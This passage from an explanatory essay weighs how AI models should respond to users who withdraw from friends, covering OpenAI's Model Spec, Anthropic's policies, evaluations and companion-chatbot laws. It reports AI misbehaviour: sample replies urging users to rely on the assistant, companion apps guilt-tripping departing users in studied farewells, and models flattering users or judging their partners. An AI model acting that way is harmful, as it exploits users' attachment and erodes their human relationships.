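| Suggest contacting a friend | Yes, as an offer | Only if the assistant has cost him contact he misses | Yes, openly and once | No |
| Limit use | No | No | No | No |

Under all four arguments, an assistant may ask Martin what he wants and give him balanced information. Asking is particularly useful because his answer could affect whether the other replies are appropriate. He might say that he misses his friends, that they treated him badly, or that one of them is relying on him.

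Only some of the arguments permit the assistant to answer without comment or to suggest that the user contact a friend. Answering without comment is acceptable unless the assistant itself has caused the user to lose company he misses, in which case the developer must at least tell him honestly about that effect. Suggesting that he contact a friend requires a positive reason. The ban on exploitation does not provide one, but it allows the suggestion if the developer has another reason.

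None of the arguments justifies deepening his bond with the assistant or limiting his use of it. Promising that the assistant will always be there plays on his attachment, and the promise may be false. Cutting him off until he has seen somebody would make human contact a requirement instead of an opportunity, and would enforce a claim that even his friends may not enforce. It would also use his attachment to pressure him, which a developer may not do even for a good cause.

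## What developers tell their models to do, and what the models do

Developers have already had to choose replies for people like Martin, because an assistant with millions of users will receive remarks like his every day. OpenAI has published its choice in the most detail. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how its models should behave, tells the assistant to support users' connection to the wider world, even if they see it as a companion. The spec also forbids any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". OpenAI added this rule, called "Respect real-world ties", in October 2025 to discourage language and behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

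### A rule that users cannot switch off

OpenAI gives every instruction in the Spec one of five levels of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

| Level | Who can override an instruction at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | Respect real-world ties |
| System | OpenAI | Speak only in the preset voice |
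| Developer | Businesses that build products on the model | Inform users about legal or medical matters without giving definitive advice |
| User | Users and those businesses, by asking explicitly | Be supportive when someone discusses their mental health |
| Guideline | Anyone, even by implication | Avoid swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

Surprisingly, OpenAI gives the rule on real-world ties root authority, a level it reserves mostly for preventing catastrophes, physical harm and lawbreaking. It prefers to put instructions at the lowest level to avoid paternalism. A user can tell the assistant to drop its sympathetic manner in a conversation about depression, but cannot tell it to act as a jealous partner who wants to keep the user away from friends.

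A reasonable argument for this is that a protection against unhealthy attachment would do little good if attached users could switch it off, since they are the most likely to want to. A business that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models and earns more when users stay longer would also have a reason to switch it off. The rule still lets such a business offer a companion, as long as the companion does not undermine users' other relationships. A business that dislikes this restriction can use another developer's model.

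Because the rule has root authority, Martin cannot get the assistant to agree that it is all the company he needs. It is less clear whether he can tell it never to mention his friends again. The assistant could probably agree to that without breaking the prohibition, since staying silent about them would not undermine his relationships. But the instruction to support his connection to the wider world also has root authority, and a model that took it literally might keep bringing up his friends.

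### Four conversations

OpenAI illustrates the rule with four short exchanges, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable reply. In the exchange most like Martin's case, the user feels like giving up on people and wonders whether to stop talking to friends who never understand. In the acceptable reply, the assistant sympathises and says a short break can be fine, but warns that talking to nobody might make the user lonelier in the long run. It then asks whether the user has considered telling the friends how they feel or talking to someone else they trust. In the unacceptable reply, the assistant agrees that people let you down and suggests relying on "what you already have here with me".

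The acceptable reply gives information and suggests contact, which are two of the six possible replies to Martin. It suits a user who is upset and still undecided better than Martin, who has already stopped answering his friends and feels better. The assistant also suggests that the friends may care after all, without first finding out what they did. That would be a poor start if they had been cruel, though mentioning someone else to trust makes it less harmful.

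Another user feels "a little lonely tonight". In the acceptable reply, the assistant offers to talk about whatever is on the user's mind or about something else, asks what would help most, and does not mention other people. In the unacceptable reply, it says it wishes it could hold the user and describes how happy their conversations make it. OpenAI therefore does not expect the assistant to redirect every lonely user to a friend. That is sensible for one evening, since a friendly chat relieves loneliness for a while. But the example covers only one message, not a user who writes the same thing every night for three months.

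A third user asks whether to break up with a man they are no longer sure they like. The assistant should leave the decision to the user and ask when things began to change. It should not say that anyone who asks the question already knows the answer. This example shows that OpenAI does not want the assistant to defend human relationships regardless of their quality. It also addresses a real problem, since Sharma and colleagues found that some Claude users had ended relationships after the model passed judgment on their partners.

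The last user is developing romantic feelings for the assistant and asks if that is okay. The acceptable answer is yes, as long as the feelings don't affect the user's relationships or make the user withdraw from "what really matters in life". This phrase comes closer to a view of the good life than anything else in the four acceptable replies. The assistant implies that it knows what matters, when it could have asked the user.

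### Whether the rule promotes a way of living

Another rule in the same document, "Don't have an agenda", appears to forbid this sort of influence. It bars the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis. OpenAI also says its aim is to assist humanity rather than shape it.

A developer can prohibit its assistant from undermining relationships and still stay neutral about how people live. The prohibition limits what the assistant may do and leaves Martin free to give up his friends for his books. It is close to the ban on exploitation that even a neutral developer needs.

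The instruction to "support the user's connection to the wider world" is more ambiguous. It could mean only that the assistant should not interfere with that connection, which is how it behaves in the examples of the lonely evening and the break-up. Or it could mean that the assistant should encourage people to keep in touch, as it does with the user who is giving up on friends. It warns that user of the risk of isolation but doesn't mention that some people are happier with fewer friends, which looks like selective emphasis. OpenAI could reply that the assistant is following OpenAI's agenda, not its own, which fits the wording, but the user is steered just as much either way.

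The word "desire" also makes the rule hard to apply. The prohibition covers Martin losing interest in his friends because the assistant has been flattering him, but not because he prefers reading. The assistant would have trouble telling which had happened, and Martin might too. There may also be many cases in between. In the four-week trial that Shi and colleagues analysed, people assigned to have personal conversations with ChatGPT came to prefer humans for such conversations less often. If every such shift counted as undermining the desire for human contact, the rule would forbid much of the emotional support that OpenAI tells its models to give. It makes more sense as a rule against large effects and deliberate tactics.

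OpenAI generally avoids acting on its own view of what is good. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to follow on that basis, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the assistant should write it without first raising ethical questions. An assistant can do this and still speak up when a user says they feel like giving up on people, because that user is partly asking for a response to the feeling, whereas the entrepreneur has asked for a specific piece of work.

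The rule mainly limits the assistant's conduct, and it promotes sociable living only in parts of two examples. OpenAI could remove most of the conflict by having the assistant ask what the friends did before it warns about loneliness, and ask the user in love what matters to them.

### Later versions

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant should encourage the involvement of parents and other trusted adults when it detects a credible risk. OpenAI says an August 2026 update clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers.

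OpenAI announced a larger revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision organises the guidance around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also adds a default on supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Newsroom America's short summary lists no change to the rule on real-world ties, but it could easily have omitted one.

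The most relevant new passage concerns what users would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs and risks paternalism. The model may point out information or consequences the user has overlooked, such as the possibility that they could later regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

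In Martin's case, this favours asking whether he wants the change to last over telling him he will miss his friends. New guidance on context should also help. It covers how the model may use memories and earlier conversations to understand what a person wants, including any wish Martin expressed months ago to keep up with his friends.

Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with basically the same levels of authority, but criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers. Obvious examples would be a serious weakness on this subject. Almost everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't declare its love to a lonely user, so a developer learns little from writing that down. An example of a contented user who has gradually stopped seeing people would be far more useful.

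### What other developers promise and sell

Anthropic's account of how Claude handles emotional conversations focuses on suicide, self-harm and flattery. Anthropic says Claude should respond to suicidal thoughts with compassion and point the user toward helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family. A separate small model scans Claude.ai conversations for signs of risk and displays a banner with sources of human help, drawn from a network covering more than 170 countries. These measures are for emergencies and do not cover how Claude should respond to someone who is only lonely or withdrawn.

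Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Under it, when someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic accepts forms of reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is.

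Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. One difference for users is predictability. Someone who reads OpenAI's examples has a fair idea of what ChatGPT is supposed to say to a person giving up on friends. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment, which might serve an unusual case like Martin's better but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when Claude has judged wrongly. The companies agree on the main point, that their assistants should offer emotional support without becoming a user's only source of it.

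Replika, a companion app, has advertised itself as "the AI companion who cares" and as "always on your side". A companion that always takes the user's side is comforting after a bad day, but it will also side with them in every quarrel with a friend. In 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, released animated companions, including a flirtatious character called Ani whose affection for the user grows as they talk. Character.AI lets adults talk to characters of almost any kind, but in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with them.

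Most companion apps are free at first and charge for features such as voice calls and image generation (Psychiatric Times, 2026). Users therefore form the relationship before they learn what a fuller version costs, and by then it is harder to leave. Many of these apps also let users decide whether the companion can flirt.

### How much a higher score means

OpenAI tests whether its models follow its policy on emotional reliance, using another language model to grade their replies. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the grader found no breach of the policy in 50.7% of replies from the version of ChatGPT's default model released on 15 August 2025, and in 97.6% of replies from the version released on 3 October.

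These figures come from a test that OpenAI made deliberately hard and built around cases its existing models handled badly, so those models were almost certain to score low. The figures therefore don't mean that half of ChatGPT's replies to attached users used to be harmful, and they make the improvement look larger than it was in ordinary use.

Other measurements show smaller improvements. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of the policy by about 80% in real conversations, compared with a 95% reduction in failures on the test. Clinicians who judged 507 replies in difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, though many remained. Because the clinicians' comparison uses an older model as its baseline, it can't show how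 much of the gap between 42% and 95% is due to the automated grader.

Pairs of clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply only 71 to 77% of the time across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health topics. A score of 97.6% therefore means that the model closely follows OpenAI's written policy, as the grader interprets it. It can't show how often the model gives the right answer, because clinicians don't agree on the right answer to many of the questions.

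OpenAI publishes an example of a reply it considers good, to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The assistant thanks the user and explains that it is there to add to the good things people give them, and that real people can surprise and challenge them. It adds that "you deserve connection with others too", then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. This goes further than most of the examples in the Spec, because the assistant argues for human company with someone who has only stated a preference. The closing question is the best part because the answer can show what stands in the way, such as friends who are judgmental or asleep when the user wants to talk.

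OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1.5 million per billion, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company warns that false alarms make such rare cases hard to count. For example, if one user in a thousand were attached, a detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else would flag 0.15% of users, nearly half of them by mistake. The true figure could also be higher, since a person can be deeply attached without writing anything that reveals it.

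None of these measurements shows what happened to the users. The grader reads only the model's replies, so a model could score 0.976 even if the people it talked to saw their friends no more often than before. The score is still useful because it can reveal when a model tells users to rely on it instead of other people, which is wrong whether or not they do it.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of scenarios that OpenAI also uses to test its models against the Spec as a whole. The company reports broad improvement over successive models, but notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. Because the suite has only a few examples for each rule, it is better at finding rules that models ignore than at measuring how reliably they follow any one rule.

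### Longer conversations

People who rely on an assistant for company talk to it for months, while many tests examine a single reply. Anthropic's results for its late-2025 models show that this difference matters. The first three rows of the table cover conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the last covers flattery. A dash means Anthropic gave no figure.

| Share of appropriate replies | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
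|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Long simulated conversation | 56% | 86% | 78% | – |
| Taking over a difficult real conversation | 36% | 91% | 73% | – |
| Taking over a conversation that may have involved flattery | – | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |

For the last two rows, Anthropic gave the model a real conversation with an older Claude and had it write the next reply as if the earlier ones were its own. Models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already, so changing direction is hard. Opus 4.1 looked nearly perfect on single messages but handled only about half of the long conversations well. Its successors narrowed that gap but rarely corrected course in the flattery test. Anthropic did not select those conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

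Something similar could happen with Martin. An assistant that would answer his remark carefully if he opened with it might answer differently after six weeks of agreeing with his complaints about those same friends. Developers could test this by placing his remark at the end of a long, friendly conversation.

Anthropic attributes the flattery results partly to a trade-off with warmth. Haiku 4.5 did best because Anthropic had trained it to push back more. Users could find this excessive, and the company reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. A developer with no wish to isolate anyone can therefore end up with a model that is reluctant to question what its users tell it.

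*INTIMA* (2025), by the independent researchers Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, tested how models respond to attempts at companionship. Its 368 prompts cover 31 behaviours that people show toward AI companions, in four categories: the traits users see in the assistant, their emotional investment, their vulnerabilities, and intimacy. The researchers classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neither. All four models, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, though in markedly different ways.

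The result predates OpenAI's rule and current models. A reply that reinforces companionship is also not necessarily harmful, since a warm answer to a lonely person can reinforce it without affecting their friendships. But the study shows that general-purpose models acted as companions when users invited them to, without instruction from a developer. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an OpenAI essay written before the rule, gives a likely reason: a model's behaviour combines explicit design decisions with the intended and unintended ways those decisions generalise.

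Written policy is also a poor guide to what a model does after a user refuses help. Anthropic wants Claude to provide resources "without being overbearing". In the simulated crises that Nepal and colleagues studied, Claude soon stopped recommending outside help, while Google's Gemini kept recommending it. Either pattern could be described in general terms as a reasonable balance between persistence and respect, so seeing the difference requires a test that continues after the refusal.

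### The money on the other side

Companies that charge for companionship have a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how six popular companion apps respond when users try to leave, using 200 replies to farewells from each app. Five of the apps used some form of emotional manipulation, in 37% of replies on average. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, the wellness-oriented Flourish, never did this.

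Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something interesting the user would miss. Others acted neglected, pressed the user with questions, ignored the goodbye, or wrote as though they were physically holding the user back. Such replies take advantage of good manners. Most people soften a goodbye and feel rude walking away from a question, which serves them well with friends.

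In experiments measuring the effect, 3,300 American adults chatted with a companion and received either a manipulative reply or a plain one when they said goodbye. The most effective manipulation increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People who get a plain farewell usually write little more, so this does not mean that anyone stayed 14 times as long overall. People continued out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the company's statistics count an irritated user who writes back to object as engaged.

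People who noticed the manipulation were also more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it, especially after clingy or coercive replies. A company that measures success by session length would therefore favour the tactics, while one that looks at how many customers remain after a year might drop them. Hinting at something interesting is probably the tactic that will last longest, because it annoys people less. The experiments did not run long enough to show whether the tactics reduce the time people spend with friends.

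General-purpose assistants face a weaker version of this pressure. A subscriber who pays a fixed price costs the company more in computing the more they talk, but may also be less likely to cancel. A service that depends on advertising earns more the longer people stay. User ratings add to the pressure, since Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred flattering replies. Anthropic trains Claude partly on people's feedback about how it should act, alongside its own ideas about Claude's character, so it has to keep the feedback from overwhelming those ideas.

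OpenAI promises to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The promise is valuable because it rules out the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. But it lets OpenAI decide which time is beneficial. Martin's evening conversations are pleasant and he chose them, but they may be replacing his friends, so OpenAI could count them as beneficial or not.

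OpenAI also relies on competition to restrain the businesses that build on its models. In the Spec, OpenAI explains that it gives them broad latitude because those that impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. That is sensible for restrictions, which users notice and dislike. Competition offers less protection against an app that is too agreeable, because users may spend more time using it.

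## Who should set the default: users, developers or regulators

Martin has never told the assistant how to treat remarks about his friends, so someone else has set the default for him, usually the developer, within whatever limits the law sets. Who should set it depends on what each party knows about the user, what it stands to gain, what right it has to decide, and whether it can keep the default in place when the user is tired and would rather keep talking.

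### Users

Martin has the best claim to set the default on the first three tests. He knows what his friends are like, he lives with most of the consequences, and an adult needs no mandate to decide how much company to keep. But he may not realise how months of conversation with the assistant have changed his habits, and he is bad at keeping to his own rules because he can undo them in seconds.

Even when users can change whether an assistant encourages human relationships, the developer who sets the default chooses for everyone who leaves the setting alone. Under an opt-out setting, the assistant encourages contact with other people until the user tells it to stop, while under an opt-in setting it does so only if the user asks. Both give users the same options, but if only 5% of a million users ever changed the setting (an invented figure), encouragement would reach 950,000 people under opt-out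 and 50,000 under opt-in.

A developer could instead ask users whether they want the assistant to encourage human relationships or stay neutral. It is better to ask after a user has talked about their private life a few times than at sign-up, because they then have some experience to judge by. Someone who signs up for help with a spreadsheet can't know whether they will later talk to the assistant about a divorce, and Shi and colleagues describe how emotional support often grows out of such tasks.

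Users can also set limits for themselves in advance. For example, a user could tell the assistant to object if they talk for more than an hour on a weeknight. There is some evidence that such limits work on phones. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found that people given a tool for limiting their own future use spent about 16% less time on social media and similar apps. This may not hold for assistants, because users can argue with an assistant in a way they can't with a timer.

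It is hard to decide how strict the binding should be. Martin would soon learn to ignore a single sentence of objection, but if the assistant refused to continue until morning, it might refuse on the night his father went into hospital. One compromise is to let him carry on after a ten-minute wait and to delay any change to the rule until the next day. The rule would have to be a setting outside the conversation, because assistants normally follow a user's latest instruction. Martin could still open a rival's app. The limit would be hard paternalism if a developer imposed it, but it is unobjectionable when Martin has asked for it and can cancel it the next day.

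Martin's wishes may also change as he uses the assistant. Suppose he asks in January to be told when he is neglecting his friends, and in June says he no longer wants that. He may have discovered that he likes being alone, or five months of the assistant's easy company may have changed what he wants, as the trials suggest can happen. Nobody can say for certain whether to trust his January request or his June one. The assistant could show him what he wrote in January and ask whether it still holds, which would give him a chance to notice the change and leave the decision with him. Doing this twice a year would probably be enough.

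None of this helps people who never open the settings and who dismiss any question that pops up. They may well be the majority, and their assistant still needs a default for how to respond when they mention their friends.

### Developers

A developer can see things about Martin that he may have missed, for instance that his conversations have moved from lunchtime to midnight, or that he has stopped mentioning anybody by name. It can also compare him with millions of other users, run experiments and act quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI released a model that followed its policy on emotional reliance much more closely, and published its rule on real-world ties. California approved its law on companion chatbots the same month, but companies don't have to file their first annual reports under it until July 2027.

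The same knowledge is just as useful for keeping Martin talking, and a company that profits from attention has a reason to use it that way. A developer also has no mandate from the people it influences. Its managers answer to owners and investors, and they can drop a good rule in the next release. They have no control over competitors' products, so a developer that gives up a profitable tactic may lose customers to one that keeps it.

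OpenAI has tried to get some public authority for its rules. In August 2025 it reported on an exercise in which more than 1,000 people from around the world judged how its models should answer contested questions. It found that their views mostly agreed with its Model Spec, and it changed parts of the document where they did not. Such an exercise can reveal a rule that most people find strange, but the company chose the questions and decided which objections to accept. A thousand people are also a small sample of the users of a worldwide product, though a well-chosen sample can be informative.

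Even a larger and fairer consultation would probably favor an assistant that encourages company, because most people like company. People who are content alone would be outvoted, and the argument for neutrality is largely about protecting them from the majority's idea of a good life. Consultation is more useful for finding out which replies people find pushy, or what they would want to know before relying on an assistant for company. Participants should judge whole months of conversation as well as single replies, because flattery is most attractive in a single reply.

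Competition could give users some protection if companies offered different defaults and users could choose between them. However, people choose an assistant for its price or coding skill, not for how it treats lonely people, which they can't easily check beforehand. An assistant that remembers two years of someone's life is also hard to leave. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, therefore want people to be able to take their data with them and companies to give departing users technical and emotional support. With these measures and short public descriptions of each default, competition would protect users better than it does now.

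### Regulators, and the laws in force

A legislature knows nothing about an individual user such as Martin, but it can require companies to hand over figures that no user could obtain. If elected, it also has a right to make rules for everyone, which no developer has. Legislators respond to voters, who notice tragedies much more than a slow loss of friends, so laws on chatbots deal mostly with suicide, sex and children. Only regulators can bind every company at once, but they are slow and have no power outside their own jurisdiction.

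Four sets of rules in force in December 2026 apply to adults as well as minors. One is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. That probably includes ChatGPT and Martin's assistant, because the law exempts productivity tools only if they are used for nothing else. Companies must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and must publish a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

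New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, is narrower than California's. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* counts a system as a companion only if its makers designed it to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Martin's assistant could therefore fall under California's law but not New York's, even if he used it the same way in both states. The New York Legislature's *Section 1702* (2025) requires companies to notify users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours after that. Companies must also have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thinking.

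New York and California enforce their AI companion laws differently. Only California lets injured users sue (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to suicide prevention (New York Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703*, 2025).

China's interim measures, in force since 15 July 2026, go much further. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They forbid providers from pandering to users to the point of inducing dependence and damaging their real relationships (full text in Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Providers may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. They must remind users of the time after every two hours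 of continuous use, warn them more prominently if they seem dependent, and let them leave as soon as they ask. That last rule would outlaw the attempts to keep users from leaving that De Freitas and colleagues found in American companion apps.

The exclusions for work assistants and question-answering services apply only when there is no continuing emotional interaction, so an assistant used as Martin uses his is a borderline case. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the measures probably don't reach providers based abroad. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has been harmed. The power to shut down a service and the duty to submit a safety assessment before launch, and again at one million registered users, matter more. Singer and Sheehan wrote in *China Is Worried About AI Companions.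 Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026) that an earlier draft could impose significant new burdens on companies.

The Chinese rules also show a risk of letting the state set the default. The article that protects users' relationships also bans content that violates "socialist core values". Officials who can decide when a chatbot is pandering to a user can use much the same powers to decide which opinions it may express.

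Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI systems in general, has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that made a user feel guilty for leaving would be manipulative, but a regulator would struggle to show that one more hour of conversation was a significant harm. Even so, companies have good reason to be careful, because national authorities can fine them up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices. The Act also requires providers to make clear that a chatbot is AI unless this is obvious.

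The table adds two state laws for minors, discussed below, that Californian and New York legislators passed in 2026.

| Law | Ages | Does it ban exploiting attachment? | Does it require disclosure that the chatbot is AI? | Does it promote human contact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All, with extra duties for known minors | No | Yes, if users might be misled | Only by referral in a crisis |
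| New York, companion law | All | No | Yes, at the start and every three hours | Only by referral in a crisis |
| China, interim measures | All, stricter for minors | Yes | Yes | Not directly, but services may not aim to replace it |
| EU AI Act | All | Only where significant harm is likely | Yes, unless obvious | No |
| California, Adam's Law (main duties from July 2027) | Under 18 | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | No, but chatbots may not discourage children from taking health or safety concerns to an adult |
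| New York, law for minors (from January 2027) | Under 18 | Yes | Chatbots may not pose as human | No, but chatbots may not urge isolation |

None of these laws requires an assistant to encourage ordinary users to see friends, and the two American laws that cover adults don't forbid an assistant from exploiting their attachment. They rely on notices, which may do little for people who already know they are talking to an AI. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026), from the research institute Data & Society, recommends that states restrict designs that encourage dependence or discourage people from leaving, for users of all ages. It would keep disclosures but have them describe the system's limits and the signs of dependence, which users may not know.

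Bills in the US Congress focus on minors. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would in its original form bar minors from AI companions, require companies to verify every user's age, and have chatbots disclose every thirty minutes that they are not human. It would also create criminal fines for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The CHAT Act, introduced a month earlier, would also require disclosure but would let minors use companions with a parent's consent. Neither bill would promote human contact for adults. Congress's term ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again.

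### Proposals to go further

Shi and colleagues think existing laws cover too few products and look at too short a period. They want lawmakers to state clearly that the laws cover general-purpose assistants, because emotional support usually begins there. They also want the law to address how a person's habits change over months. Under their proposal, new users would be told that the assistant may make them less inclined to turn to other people, and a notice would appear whenever a conversation moved from a task to emotional support. Assistants would periodically encourage users to share the same concerns with a friend, a relative or a professional. Companies would have to limit what an assistant remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, stop rewarding models for engagement in those conversations, and publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with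 less human contact.

The proposal on scope is the most convincing. Most people who use AI for companionship use general-purpose systems, so a law that depends on how developers market their products misses most of the behaviour it is meant to regulate. But the duties that come with the wider scope matter a great deal. A ban on guilt-tripping wouldn't affect someone using an assistant for spreadsheets, whereas a compulsory notice about emotional support would interrupt them whenever they complained about their boss.

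Several of the other proposals raise privacy problems. To notice that a conversation has turned emotional, a system has to monitor every conversation for emotion, and to follow a person's habits over months, it has to keep a record of them. The limit on memory would protect privacy, but it would also make an assistant worse at redirection. An assistant that could not remember that Martin wanted to keep up with two old friends would lose its best reason to mention them, and it would repeat the suggestion even if he had declined it last week. Namvarpour and colleagues instead propose giving users control of the memory, which lets Martin keep the useful part and delete the rest.

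Legally requiring assistants to encourage human relationships also raises a question of free speech. A law requiring a company to state a plain fact, such as that its product is software, is easier to defend in American courts than one requiring it to give advice about how to live. In 2018 the US Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres that objected to notices California had ordered them to display. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI.

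Whatever the courts decide, letting a government dictate what assistants say would be an odd response to worries about a developer's influence. A law requiring every assistant to recommend friendship would violate liberal neutrality more clearly than one company's default would. A ban on exploitation does not have this problem.

Little evidence also supports the proposals, which rest largely on the shift in stated preferences during the month-long ChatGPT trial. Periodic prompts are as untested as other kinds of redirection. In The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), Celeste Campos-Castillo, one of the two researchers who argued against compulsory reminders, says much more evidence is needed. She points out that the risks of a mistaken rule would fall mostly on people who turn to chatbots because they lack support or medical care.

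An audit that only measured correlation could not separate cause from effect. A law could instead require the largest developers to run a randomised trial of their defaults and publish the results, whatever they were. This would burden users less than compulsory prompts, and legislators would learn whether prompts were worth requiring.

### Minors

The case against paternalism depends on people being competent to run their own lives, so it is weaker for children. Almost nobody thinks a ten-year-old should decide alone how many hours to spend with a chatbot, and parents already have authority over a child's friendships and bedtime. Children are also still learning to disagree and make up, and an AI that never quarrels lets them easily avoid practicing this. About two thirds of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots, and 16% use them several times a day or almost constantly, according to Pew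 figures cited by The State News.

Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably relevant to teenagers. The posts described comfort, a place to explore identity and practice for real relationships, but also dependence and trouble at school and with friends. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so they can't show how common these experiences are among teenagers in general. But the guilt is a reason to restrict clinging behaviour by chatbots directly, since reminding users that the chatbot is software would not remove that guilt.

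California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, restricts how chatbots interact with children. It is named after Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family told the Senate that the chatbot came to present itself as a closer confidant than his own brother. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest in children, claiming to understand them in a special way, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Memory between conversations is off by default, with some exceptions allowed from the age of sixteen. Sessions are limited to one hour and daily use to two hours. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

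Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but for emotional harm they have to show serious distress, so a child who had only drifted away from her friends would probably have no claim. The law also removes SB 243's duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so there appears to be a six-month gap between the end of the old duties and the start of most of the new ones.

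New York's governor signed the state's law for minors, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, so it clearly covers general-purpose assistants, which the state's law on AI companions may not. It bans flattery, emotional appeals, any suggestion of a personal relationship, and encouragement to self-isolate. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

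Some of the law's bans, meant to stop chatbots from acting like friends, could also prevent helpful replies. Suppose a fifteen-year-old writes what Martin wrote, that she has stopped answering her friends and feels better for it. The law forbids unsolicited questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what she wrote, so a cautious lawyer might worry about the assistant asking whether she missed them. The law also bars the assistant from using personal information from an earlier session, so it could not remind her that she had been looking forward to a friend's birthday. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law, and could use them to clarify that a single question pointing toward other people is allowed.

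China bars providers from offering virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18, and requires a guardian's consent before they offer other services of this kind to children under 14. The ban is easier to enforce than one on excessive flattery, because an official can see whether an app offers a virtual partner.

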